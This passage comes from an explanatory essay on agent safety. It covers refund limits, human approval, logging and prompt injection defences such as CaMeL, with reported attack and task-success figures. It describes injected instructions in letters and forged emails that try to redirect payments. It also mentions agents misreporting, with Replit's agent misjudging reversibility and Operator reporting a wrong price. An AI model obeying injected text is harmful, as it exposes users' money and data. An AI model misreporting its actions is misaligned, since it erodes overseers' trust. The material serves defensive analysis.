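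Ordinary code can enforce rules that a model might not follow. For example, a program can reject any refund above $100, whatever reason the agent gives. A shop would also need a daily limit, because 3,000 wrong refunds of $100 would cost it $300,000. But fixed rules also block reasonable exceptions, and developers have to keep the rules up to date. Nick Ung of Lyft told Lorica that too much scripting can stop an agent from handling situations its developers didn't foresee. Lyft therefore limits what its agents may do without dictating every step.

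Asking for confirmation is most useful before an action that is costly or hard to reverse. Suppose 5% of the shop's requests involve refunds above $100, and a clerk needs four minutes to check each one. Checking only those refunds would take ten hours of work a day, compared with 200 hours if the agent asked about every request.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends basing the level of human approval on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it once an agent has shown that it is reliable. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an error. A shop with 150 large refunds a day could complete those in 20 days, but a household whose assistant makes one large purchase a week would need nearly 58 years.

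Being able to undo an action reduces the damage from mistakes, as the recovered database shows. A shop can hold each payment for a day before sending it, but customers then wait longer for their money. A program can move deleted files to a temporary folder, which means the company has to store data it meant to get rid of. Some actions, such as sending an email or phoning a restaurant, can't be undone. People also need a way to know which actions are reversible that doesn't depend on the agent, since Replit's agent was wrong about this.

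Finally, the scaffold should keep its own log of the agent's actions. Operator's report gave the wrong price, while Fowler learned from the card company's alert that a purchase had gone through. Logging doesn't make an agent less capable, but somebody has to read the logs, and they can expose private information. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data.

### Hostile text in emails and web pages

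All these limits help against accidents, but an agent that reads other people's text is also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them. This is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text.

The earlier break-even calculations don't work here because they depend on a steady failure rate, and an attacker looks for the cases that fail and repeats them. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. He endorses the stricter rule that untrusted text an agent has read should not be able to trigger any action with consequences.

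Newer models resist these attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on agents without any special defence succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and never with GPT-5.5. But the researchers caution that this result may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark. Larger tests, in which people adapted their attacks to the model, have found weaknesses in every frontier model tested.

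Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is designed to protect against attacks without relying on the model to spot them. It uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and can check that information against security rules before each action.

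For a refund, the program might fetch the customer's letter, use the second model to identify the item mentioned, look up the price and pay the original card. If the letter also contains an instruction to pay a different account, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step for that. A customer can still lie about a cracked kettle, since the letter determines which item the shop refunds, but shops already have ways of dealing with dishonest customers.

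This protection makes agents less useful, because the first model must plan everything before seeing any of the data. It needs to know in advance what form each tool's results will take, and it can't devise a new approach when something unexpected turns up. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks, each handled by a team of agents. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no security rules, and adding them could lower success further.

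*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports worse results for CaMeL. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing system completed 59. The competing system's developers had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so the October figures are probably a fairer guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

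Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a team of agents. When one agent passes on text it has read, the next may treat that text as an instruction from that agent. With CaMeL on every agent, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded on average, down from 12.9% without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by having agents send instructions and data separately, which lowered task success by another 3.2 points.

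### Why an open-ended assistant is harder to protect

A refund desk can handle much of this burden because it needs only a few actions, its developers can write and test most of the plan themselves, and staff can take the requests that don't fit the plan. But an assistant that accepts any chore has to work on websites its developers have never seen, while holding its owner's passwords, payment details and private messages.

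*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since the planning model can't see the screen, it has to prepare for whatever might appear there, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in a simpler test with fixed tools. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without these restrictions.

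Even then, a fake button could send an agent down the wrong branch of its plan. Security rules are also much harder to write for clicks than for refunds. A program can detect that a $4,000 refund is too large, but a click might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

The company behind the assistant also controls less of what happens. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation runs by itself from those that share a platform with other organisations and those that operate on the open internet. The further an agent operates from its own organisation, the more its safety depends on other people's systems and rules. A shop can change its own order database if the database turns out to be unsafe, but the maker of a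 household assistant can't redesign every site the assistant visits.

Many everyday chores also consist of following instructions in someone else's message. A school might email parents to ask them to fill in a form, pay $20 for a trip and reply by Friday. Foerster and colleagues note that designs like CaMeL have fundamental difficulty with tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted text. The assistant has to follow the email's instructions to do the chore, but then a forged email could redirect the payment. The assistant could ask its owner to approve each step, but the owner would then have to read the email to check it.
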